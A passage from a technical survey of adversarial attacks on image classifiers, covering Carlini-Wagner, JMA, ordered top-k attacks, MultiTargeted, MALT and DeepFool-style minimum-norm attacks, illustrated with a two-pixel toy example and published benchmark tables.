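$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta),$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \Big).$$

The constant now multiplies f instead of the distance. With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds t's score, and it is zero once t's score equals or exceeds theirs. Only the distance term then matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original.

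On the two-pixel image with target C, f starts at 0.4 and falls by 1 per unit of darkening in the first pixel. The second pixel has no effect on f, so the attack changes only the first. At c = 0.5, the best compromise is to darken the first pixel by 0.25, and the label is still A. At c = 0.8, the image reaches the boundary at (0.1, 0.5), which is the true minimum, and every larger c gives the same result.

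In a deep network, too large a c is harmful because the first steps follow whatever direction lowers f fastest, regardless of distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. In the two-pixel case, a search starting at c = 1 would succeed there, fail at 0.5 and 0.75, succeed at 0.875, and continue narrowing towards 0.8. In their comparison of objectives, they ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of the optimiser Adam. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they could find for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

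They chose f from seven candidates. With random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger than f's (an average L2 norm of 4.35 against 3.47). Three candidates built on probabilities instead of logits reached the target only 44% to 55% of the time. Cross-entropy's gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and about 1/2 near the adversarial one, so a c large enough to move the search away from the original image was far too large by the end.

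To keep pixels valid, they replace each pixel value with a function of a new, unrestricted variable w:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right).$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can adjust w freely. In theory, clipping after every step interferes with optimisers like Adam that build up momentum, and clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the search gets stuck. In practice, the change of variables did better than clipping inside the objective (3.47 against 4.11, where lower is better) but slightly worse than clipping after every step (3.41). The change of variables is now closely associated with the attack, though the choice of f mattered more.

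The parameter κ sets how far t's logit must exceed every other logit before the attack stops increasing the lead. With κ = 0.1, the attack on the two-pixel image must turn the first pixel completely black, because C's logit is exactly 0.1 there. No valid image allows a larger lead. Carlini and Wagner found that perturbations made with a larger κ were more likely to fool a second network as well.

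The other two norms need workarounds. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, fixes it at its original value and repeats until the L2 attack fails. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding them. Penalising the L-infinity norm directly works badly because the penalty affects only the largest change, and the search swings back and forth between two nearly equal ones. The L-infinity attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ and lowers τ by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

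With random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56. The saliency-map attack couldn't run on ImageNet because each step compares every pair of pixel values. None of the patterns Carlini and Wagner produced from black images were recognisable as digits, so a network evidently needs much less than a digit's shape to assign its label. When Papernot and colleagues had started from a black image, four of their patterns looked like the target digits, which had suggested that the attack revealed the features the network uses.

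### Easy, random and hard targets

The difficulty of a chosen-class attack depends on the choice, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases. In the average case, they pick the target at random from the wrong labels. For the best and worst cases, they attack every wrong label and keep the easiest or the hardest. On ImageNet they tried 100 random labels instead of all 999. Their attacks succeeded every time, with these average distances:

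| Dataset and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Under L2, the worst case is about twice the best on MNIST and seven times the best on ImageNet, so a distance for a "targeted attack" means little unless the researchers also say how they picked the targets. (The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and an image that is already misclassified needs no change in the best case, which pulls that average down.)

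Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their average changes of 0.006 and 0.01 are slightly larger, at about one and a half and two and a half storage steps, but still invisible.

Older methods did worse as the target became harder. Carlini and Wagner let FGSM change the image by any amount, but it reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST digits and 2% of ImageNet photographs, and it almost never reached the hardest target. The iterative version of FGSM almost always succeeded, but for the hardest ImageNet targets it needed a change of 0.03, three times as large as the change Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

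### The attack on defensive distillation

In 2016, defensive distillation appeared to stop chosen-class attacks almost completely. The defence first trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T, the temperature, before softmax. That network's output probabilities then serve as training labels for a second network of the same design, also trained at temperature T. Once deployed, the second network runs without the division. At T = 100, the success rate of the saliency-map attack reportedly fell from about 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM.

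Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke defensive distillation the same month by slightly modifying an existing attack. The second network was trained with its logits divided by 100, so the logits grew about a hundredfold. Without the division, the output probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient rounds to 0. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes, and forced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images by altering 4.7% of the pixels.

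Carlini and Wagner's full attack works on logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradient. It reached its target on every image under all three norms. For random targets, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the defence's benefit marginal. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, which is more than marginal as a ratio, but a norm of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 colour values still changes each by less than three storage steps. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, while the distance their own attack needed did not change (a correlation of −0.05). FGSM kept failing even after they scaled the logits down, and they could not explain why.

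### Outputs other than one score per class

The function f compares t with one rival at a time and does not account for how a change affects the remaining logits. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *JMA* that this is nearly optimal for ordinary classifiers, which use one-hot encoding (one output per class, trained towards 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest). It suits other designs less well. Some networks give each class a codeword of pluses and minuses and return the class whose codeword best matches the outputs, so an attacker has to shift many outputs together. A multi-label classifier outputs a yes or no for each of several labels, such as person, car and dog, and the attacker's target is a whole pattern of these outputs.

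JMA stands for Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack. It approximates the effect of a small perturbation as Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. If the attacker wants to shift the outputs by a given amount d, the smallest perturbation that does so is

$$\delta = J^T (JJ^T)^{-1} d, \qquad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|^2 = d^T (JJ^T)^{-1} d.$$

The expression on the right is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which weights each direction in output space by how much the pixels must change to move the output that way. JMA then searches for the d that brings the output into the target's region with the smallest such distance.

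The two-pixel image shows why the weighting matters. A's logit never changes, so d only needs entries for B and C. The smallest change in the logits raises C by 0.4 and leaves B where it is. The attacker must darken the first pixel by 0.4 and brighten the second by 0.3 to cancel the resulting fall in B, which makes an L2 distance of 0.5. The smallest change in the pixels lets B's logit fall by 1.2. This changes the logits much more, but the L2 distance in pixels is only 0.4.

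Finding the best d means minimising a quadratic function under linear conditions, which Tondi and colleagues reduce to a standard problem called non-negative least squares. If the network were linear, one step would reach the target. When one step isn't enough, JMA takes a short step in the same direction and recomputes the Jacobian. Once it reaches the target, it searches back along the last step for the smallest change that still reaches it.

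On an ordinary classifier of German traffic signs, JMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack had similar success rates at comparable settings (81% and 82%). JMA took 7 seconds per image, compared with 31 minutes for Carlini-Wagner, but caused twice as much distortion by the researchers' measure. "Nearly optimal" in the paper's subtitle thus applies to the linear approximation, and not necessarily to the network. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% success on their own datasets, so a longer search or different settings might have raised the 82%.

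JMA's advantage is clearer elsewhere. On a traffic-sign classifier that used codewords, it succeeded 98% of the time in 9 seconds per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack managed 31%, and an attack designed for codewords reached 93% in 39 minutes. Tondi and colleagues also attacked a multi-label classifier that looks for 20 kinds of object, and counted an attempt as successful only if all 20 answers matched the target:

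| Answers to change, out of 20 | JMA | Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to many labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 72% |
| 20 | 26% | 0% |

In one successful attempt to change ten answers, the classifier missed the car in a photograph and instead reported a person, a cat, a cow, a dog, a sheep, a bike, a chair, a potted plant and a monitor. When JMA failed to reverse all 20 answers, it still changed many of them, and the average over all attempts was 68%. On three other networks, it changed ten of the 20 answers every time. It also changed ten answers every time on a dataset with 80 labels, although that is only an eighth of the total.

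### Dictating an ordered list

An ordinary classifier also ranks all its labels, and some attackers want to control more than the top one. An ordered top-k attack picks k labels and their order, and succeeds only if

$$z_{t_1} > z_{t_2} > \dots > z_{t_k} > \text{every other logit}.$$

An attacker might want a classifier's top three labels for a photograph of a dog to be "car", "tree" and "table", in that order. This goal is much stricter than pushing the true label out of the top k, where any other labels can take its place.

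No valid image makes the two-pixel classifier rank A last, so two of the six possible orders of its three classes are impossible. An attacker has far more freedom with real images, because a 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 150 pixel values for each of ImageNet's 1,000 logits.

*QuadAttack* (2023) handles the ordering with quadratic programming, the same type of optimisation that JMA uses. It works on the network's last internal layer, because the logits are linear in that layer's values and the conditions are easy to state there. It then uses backpropagation to search for an image that produces the desired values. Its weakness is that a small change in that layer may require a large change in the image.

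In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) present RisingAttacK, which approximates the logits as linear functions of the pixels and directly finds the smallest pixel change that satisfies the ordering. The attack condenses the 1,000 logits to a smaller set whose size depends on k. The singular value decomposition of the resulting Jacobian then gives a short list of perpendicular patterns in pixel space, the directions that affect the ranking. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these patterns, so the optimiser has to find at most a few hundred weights instead of 150,528 pixel changes. The attack repeats this at each new image. Until it achieves the ordering, it minimises the distance from the current image, which speeds up progress. Afterwards it minimises the distance from the original image to shrink the perturbation.

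Paniagua and colleagues tested four ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly, with five random target lists for each photograph and each k. Two of the networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patches. The other two, ViT-B and DeiT-B, are vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole image. The table gives success rates after 60 steps, with RisingAttacK first and *QuadAttack* second.

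| k | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| 5 | 96% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 57% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 10 | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 91% | 100% / 98% |
| 15 | 99% / 94% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 98% |
| 20 | 83% / 83% | 98% / 83% | 99% / 78% | 100% / 96% |
| 25 | 84% / 60% | 94% / 17% | 99% / 69% | 99% / 86% |
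| 30 | 66% / 21% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 33% | 52% / 6% |

RisingAttacK is clearly better at long lists of labels, but for up to five labels it succeeds no more often than *QuadAttack*. On ViT-B with k = 5, it fails on 43% of attempts, while *QuadAttack* almost always succeeds. The paper describes RisingAttacK as consistently better because it uses a score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. For ViT-B with k = 5, this score is 1.76 in RisingAttacK's favour because its successful perturbations are about a third as large. An attacker who needs the attack to succeed would choose *QuadAttack* in that case.

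Cutting RisingAttacK from 60 steps to 30 lowers its success rate at k = 30 to 56% on ViT-B, 6% on DeiT-B and almost zero on the other two models. It is also slow, taking 43 seconds per image for 60 steps on ViT-B, compared with 5 seconds for *QuadAttack*.

Paniagua and colleagues found that, for both attacks, the k labels a network ranks lowest were no harder to target than random ones. They had expected them to be harder, much as Carlini and Wagner's hardest single targets needed larger changes. The number of target labels matters much more. The average L-infinity change stays below 8/255 up to k = 20 on ResNet-50 and DeiT-B, 15 on ViT-B and 10 on DenseNet-121. At k = 30 it ranges from 13/255 on ResNet-50 to 27/255 on DenseNet-121.

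## How the two goals are related

Excluding A from the two-pixel image takes an L-infinity budget of just over 0.14, and so does forcing B. The figures agree because B is the nearer of the two labels left to the attacker. In general, let d_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that forces the label t, and d(E) the size of the smallest one that avoids every label in the excluded set E. Then

$$d(E) = \min_{t \notin E} d_t.$$

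The proof has two steps. A perturbation that forces a permitted label also avoids E, so d(E) cannot be larger than any of the d_t on the right. Conversely, the smallest perturbation that avoids E gives the image some permitted label s. It therefore forces s, so d_s cannot be larger than d(E). The argument works for any norm and any classifier that returns exactly one label. (At a boundary, where two logits tie, "smallest" means the limit that successful perturbations approach, hence "just over 0.14".)

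For the two-pixel image, excluding {A} leaves B at distance 1/7 and C at distance 0.4, so the minimum distance is 1/7. Excluding {A, B} leaves only C, so the distance is 0.4. An attack that excludes every label but one is therefore a chosen-class attack. Adding a label to E removes a term from the minimum, so the distance grows or stays the same.

Carlini and Wagner make the same point in a footnote, where they describe an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Their "best case" is the smallest distance over all targets except the true label. On ImageNet they sampled the labels, so the true minimum is probably below the 0.32 they report.

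### The dispute over which attack is stronger

Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of their experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write that targeted attacks are "much weaker". In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) treats the two statements as a factual conflict and sides with Kurakin's group.

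The two sides measure different things. Carlini and Wagner are concerned with how difficult the attack is. An image forced to the label t also counts as an excluded-class success, but the reverse is usually false. Kurakin's group counts how often attacks succeed, and Lindqvist measures how much accuracy they destroy. The identity implies that both sides are right. A budget large enough to force t on an image can also remove the true label, so an ideal excluded-class attack succeeds at least as often as any attack with a fixed target. For the two-pixel image, a budget of 0.2 is enough to reach B but not C, so an attacker who picks a random target can succeed only half the time, while one who accepts either label can always succeed.

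Google Brain's 2017 competition scored the two goals separately. Entrants had to fool defences they could neither inspect nor query, on 5,000 photographs, with perturbation limits from 4/255 to 16/255. An untargeted entry earned a point for any wrong label, and a targeted entry only for the assigned one. The same team won both tracks, scoring 0.78 on the untargeted track and 0.40 on the targeted one. Transfer between models accounts for part of this gap. The winners reported that their targeted perturbations did not transfer at all, so they computed them on several widely used models and hoped the defences were similar. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of attacks made without access to the weights, also found that targeted attacks need more queries, succeed less often and transfer less well.

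Lindqvist's figures are less convincing, because her targeted Carlini-Wagner runs were probably failing through some fault in their set-up. Her CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.3% accurate on unaltered images. The untargeted attack lowered that to 8.5%, while the version with random targets left it at 84.0%, and at κ = 40 raised it to 85.7%. Successfully forcing a random wrong label on an image also makes the classifier wrong, and Carlini and Wagner had managed this on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. Her PGD results, 44.9% accuracy with random targets and 10.9% without, are a more plausible measure of the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks.

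The extra distortion needed to force a chosen label seems to depend on the classes. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's random targets needed three times the L2 distance of their best case. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, report a small gap between targeted and untargeted attacks that narrows as images get larger. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400. Their datasets have between 10 and 30 classes, whereas ImageNet has 1,000, many of them near-duplicates like the husky and the malamute, so its nearest wrong label is likely to be unusually close and a random one much further away. The 2026 paper also gives a geometric argument for the narrowing gap, but it assumes that each class's images spread widely through the input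 space, and the paper's own measurements suggest that real images don't.

### Why several searches can beat one

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes gives better results than one untargeted attack. A perfect search would gain nothing from this, but real searches get stuck. One reason the guide gives for the difference is that many untargeted attacks lower the true label's score while targeted ones raise another label's score, and these are not exactly equivalent.

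The two-pixel image shows another reason. With a budget of 0.2, the margin loss led the attack from x towards C, and the attack failed. If the attacker increases z_B − z_A instead, the gradient is (3, 4), so both pixels brighten and the image reaches B's region. A separate run aimed at C ends with C still 0.2 behind. The attacker keeps the better of the two results and succeeds.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, blame the maximum in the margin loss for failures of this kind. They compared attack success rates for 20-step PGD with three losses:

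| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Each wrong class separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.3% | 49.1% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.9% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 78.8% | 81.2% | 83.0% |

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) found the same pattern in 64 of 68 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which set attacks on nine target classes against five untargeted restarts. It found the opposite on MNIST. Separate runs for many classes take more computation than a single run, which may explain part of the advantage in these comparisons.

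### MultiTargeted

Gowal and colleagues removed that advantage by giving both methods the same number of gradient steps. Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD with a different loss at each restart, maximizing z_t − z_y for the next wrong class t. Raising z_t above z_y is slightly easier than forcing the label t, because a third class may score higher than both. That outcome still counts as a success for an attacker who only wants to exclude y.

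The motivating example for MultiTargeted is an image that consists of a single number x, which the attacker may change by up to ε in either direction. Raising x brings the logit of class 1 closer to that of the true class, but never above it within the budget. Lowering x brings the logit of class 2 above that of the true class before the limit. PGD on the margin loss moves right from any start in the right half of the interval and fails, and moves left from any start in the left half and succeeds. With two random restarts, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. MultiTargeted uses one restart for each wrong class and succeeds every time. In a more extreme version, ordinary PGD moves in the wrong direction from most starting points, and two restarts succeed only 25% of the time.

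Their theorem generalises this. If the logits are linear in the pixels and the set of allowed images is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), then one run per wrong class always finds the best possible attack. The reason is that the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{\delta} \max_{t \neq y} \,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y} \max_{\delta} \,(z_t - z_y).$$

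The left side is the problem of maximizing the margin loss. The right side splits it into one problem per wrong class, which restates the earlier identity for a fixed budget. Each z_t − z_y is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum below its global one, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck. The margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so it is convex, and gradient ascent may end at a local maximum below the global one, depending on where it starts. Cross-entropy is also convex and can have the same problem.

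The theorem also covers a deep network that is exactly linear within the budget. For other networks the guarantee fails, because z_t − z_y can itself have poor local maxima. Dividing the restarts among the classes also leaves fewer for each, which can weaken the attack overall. Gowal and colleagues construct cases in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed, and in their experiments it did better in some cases and worse in others. The table gives accuracy under attack, with 180,000 gradient steps per image. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

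| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' model | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' model of the same size | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, a much smaller model | 74.13% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' model | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, a model trained with a defence called TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |

To find out why, they measured how much the directions of the logits' gradients varied across 100 random points around test images. The CIFAR-10 models were close to linear within the perturbation budget, and the small MNIST model was less so. The two larger MNIST models were not close to linear, and the number of restarts per loss mattered more for them. With nine times as many restarts, MultiTargeted caught up on both.

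The differences in the table are all below one percentage point, but the choice of attack can change how defences rank. Gowal and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks from another group, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise. The network with the extra layers looked more robust under ordinary PGD, and its makers had found it more robust against random targets. Under MultiTargeted, the two networks were equally robust. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers reduce the number of wrong classes an attacker can reach. Most attacks on random targets then fail, and an undirected search is more likely to fail, but an attacker who tries every class needs only one reachable class to succeed.

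### Choosing targets among 1,000 classes

On ImageNet, trying every wrong class as a target takes 999 runs per image, so attackers usually start with the ones that have the highest logits. MultiTargeted, targeting only the top two, beat ordinary PGD on all three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues target the top few in order and stop at the first success, which saved 98.5% of the computing time on CIFAR-100.

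An attack with a badly chosen target can succeed less often than one with no target. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, studied SimBA, an attack that sees only confidence scores and keeps any small change that lowers the true label's probability. On 100 ImageNet photographs and the network ResNet-50, it succeeded 43% of the time without a target and 14% with a random one. When it switched after a few steps to targeting whichever wrong class was then leading, it succeeded 70% of the time. Targeting the runner-up class on the unaltered photograph worked almost as well. Choosing a target in this way did not help an attack that already used the margin loss, or attacks against two networks trained to resist perturbations.

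The runner-up for the two-pixel image is C, which is the wrong choice. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, correct for this by dividing each class's logit gap by the speed at which the attacker can close it:

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla z_t - \nabla z_y\|_2}.$$

They prove that, for a linear classifier, the attacker needs the smallest L2 change to reach the class with the smallest score. For the two-pixel image, B scores 1/5 = 0.2 and C scores 0.4/1 = 0.4, so B takes the smaller change. Under an L-infinity limit, by the same argument, the denominator becomes the L1 norm, and the scores are 1/7 for B and 0.4 for C, which match the budgets found earlier.

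MALT scores the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, computing one gradient for each. It then attacks the nine best-scoring classes with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that also targets nine classes but picks them by logit. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. In tests, it ran about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack can stop early on more images.

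Most of that saving comes from running fewer attacks. AutoAttack's own APGD runs on nine targets take 1,800 passes, slightly fewer than MALT, and its other components account for the remaining 7,927. MALT's better targets made those components unnecessary, since it succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, across nine networks trained to resist perturbations. It rarely fooled a network on any additional images. On the ImageNet networks, it lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points, or one to three of the 5,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, the gain was at most seven images in 10,000. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists MALT's result as the lowest known accuracy for two CIFAR-100 models.

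The few extra successes include targets that a ranking by logit would have missed. In two ImageNet examples, the classes that worked had the 18th and 52nd highest logits. For one ImageNet network, Melamed and colleagues also scored all the wrong classes instead of just the top 100, and robust accuracy stayed at 59.84%.

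## Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

MALT ranks wrong classes by dividing each logit gap by the length of a gradient difference. If the boundary is flat, this quotient is exactly the distance to it. Many white-box methods that look for the smallest successful change start from the same formula.

### The distance to a flat boundary

Let y be the true label of an image x, and t a wrong one. Write G for the gap between their logits, z_y − z_t, and w for the gradient difference, ∇z_t − ∇z_y. If the logits are linear, a perturbation δ narrows the gap by w · δ (multiply matching entries and add), so it reaches the boundary between the two classes when w · δ = G. Among all perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points along w narrows the gap most, by ‖w‖₂ times that length. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap is therefore

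$$\delta = \frac{G}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{G}{\|w\|_2}.$$

It meets the boundary at a right angle.

For the two-pixel image and class B, the gap is 1 and w is (3, 4). The shortest change is (0.12, 0.16), which moves the image to (0.62, 0.66). Its length is 0.2, the same as MALT's score for B. For C, w is (−1, 0) and the distance is 0.4.

In general, the denominator for an Lp distance is the Lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Croce and Hein, 2019, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*).

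| Norm of the perturbation | Divide the gap by | Distance to B | Shortest change to B | Distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest entry of w | 0.25 | (0, 0.25) | 0.4 |
| L2 | length of w | 0.2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | sum of the entries of w | 0.143 | (0.143, 0.143) | 0.4 |

(The entries of w are taken as absolute values.) The nearest class can also depend on the norm. If C's logit at x were −0.22 instead of −0.4, C would be the nearest class under L1, and B would be the nearest under the other two norms.

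### DeepFool

A deep network's boundaries are curved, so the formula is only approximate. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply it repeatedly:

1. Compute every class's logit and gradient at the current image, and treat the logits as linear.
2. Use the formula to estimate the distance to each wrong class, and pick the nearest.
3. Take the shortest step to that class's estimated boundary.
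4. Repeat from the new image until the label changes, then multiply the total perturbation by 1.02.

The last multiplication pushes the image across the boundary, because the steps often converge to it without crossing. On the two-pixel image, one step reaches the boundary exactly, and the extra 2% raises B's logit to 0.02. With two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

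DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On ImageNet, its perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's L2 norm for the network CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. For FGSM, with the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of the images, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. FGSM is designed for L-infinity limits, so comparing the two under L2 favours DeepFool. On four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's under L2, but only about two to three times as large under L-infinity.

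DeepFool is also easy to adapt to a chosen class t. The attacker skips the comparison in step 2 and always steps towards t. Labib, Mondal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* and continue until t's probability reaches a set minimum, which serves the same purpose as κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Without this minimum, the attack on the two-pixel classifier would stop at the boundary with C, where A and C each have a probability of 47%.

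An adversarial image that has barely crossed the decision boundary is also easy to move back. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) propose a defence in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that attacks a suspected adversarial example again and accepts the resulting label, because the nearest boundary is often the one the image has just crossed. They expect the defence to have more difficulty when the image lies further from the boundary or when the attacker chose a class that the model had given a low probability.

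### Correcting DeepFool

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. For example, adding 10(x₁ − 0.5)² to B's logit bends B's boundary. This term and its gradient are zero at x, so DeepFool takes the same step as before, to (0.62, 0.66). B's logit there is now 0.14, so the image has gone past the boundary. Shrinking the perturbation until it only touches the boundary reduces its length from 0.2 to 0.177. The shortest perturbation, about (0.14, 0.096), has a length of 0.170 and points in a different direction. It changes the first pixel more because B's logit now rises faster and faster as that pixel brightens.

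In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found both faults in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network, they could typically shrink DeepFool's perturbations by about a tenth before the attack stopped working. The direction was a bigger problem. The shortest perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the boundary's perpendicular at that point should be 1. For DeepFool, the cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on the much deeper ResNet-18.

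SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes w at the point it has reached, and keeps only the part of the total perturbation r that lies along w:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

In the bent example, w at (0.62, 0.66) is (5.4, 4), so r changes from (0.12, 0.16) to about (0.154, 0.114). The new direction is 2 degrees from the best one, while DeepFool's was more than 18 degrees away. If this step takes the image back into its original class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. The table gives results for two versions of the ImageNet network ResNet-50. The second had adversarial training, meaning its training data included adversarial examples.

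| Attack | Median L2 distance, ordinary network | Median L2 distance, adversarially trained network | Gradients per image, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 1.36 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.21 | 1.17 | 82,667 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 0.81 | 900 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 0.80 | 37 |

DeepFool's median on the ordinary network was thus more than three times too large.

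Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, corrects DeepFool in other ways. DeepFool moves the image towards the boundary but does nothing to keep it near the original. FAB computes two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original, and moves to a weighted average of them. The second point gets little weight (at most 0.1 in most of the experiments) because the estimate is reliable only near the current image. Once the label changes, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, so it follows the boundary to points closer and closer to the original. It finishes with a short search along the line between the best result and the original, which removes the overshoot.

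FAB also accounts for the valid pixel range when it computes each step, whereas DeepFool computes the step without this limit and clips afterwards. For example, in the two-pixel image (0.15, 1), the second pixel is already white. DeepFool's first step towards B is (0.006, 0.008), but clipping removes the change to the second pixel, so the step closes only about a third of the gap. FAB brightens the first pixel by 0.017 and reaches the boundary in one step.

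Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the gap and the gradients equally, so it doesn't change FAB's results, but it can change those of PGD on cross-entropy. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that PGD left an accuracy of 90.2% at a budget of 8/255. Dividing the logits by a million and choosing a better step size lowered this to 2.5%, while FAB reached 0.3% without any adjustment. On a reduced version of ImageNet, however, PGD left slightly lower accuracies than FAB under L2 and L-infinity. FAB's standard version also needs the gradient of every class at each step, so for datasets with many classes Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one likely class at a time.

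*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) avoids that extra computation with FMN, which resembles PGD with a changing budget. Each iteration takes one gradient step on the margin loss within the current budget. The attack then lowers the budget if the label has changed and raises it if not, in shrinking steps, so the image crosses back and forth over the boundary while moving along it towards a closer point. However, the margin loss brings back an earlier problem. Started from the two-pixel image, FMN moves towards C and settles at a distance of 0.4, twice the true minimum, while DeepFool and FAB compare the distances and choose B. FMN can also start from an image of another class, and starting inside B's region would lead it to the true minimum.

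### Upper and lower bounds

Minimum-norm attacks yield a distance for every image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient attacks, notes that the median distance is the budget at which half the attacks succeed.

Each of these distances is an upper bound. A misclassified image at distance 0.177 means the boundary is at most that far away, but the attack may have missed a closer point. The bound can be very loose. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to resist perturbations. The median L2 distance was 5.31 with DeepFool, 3.34 with FAB, 1.37 with SuperDeepFool and 1.26 with ALMA, another minimum-norm attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network on only 4.63% of the images, even with 90,000 gradient computations per image, so testing with that attack alone might have made the network seem almost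 invulnerable.

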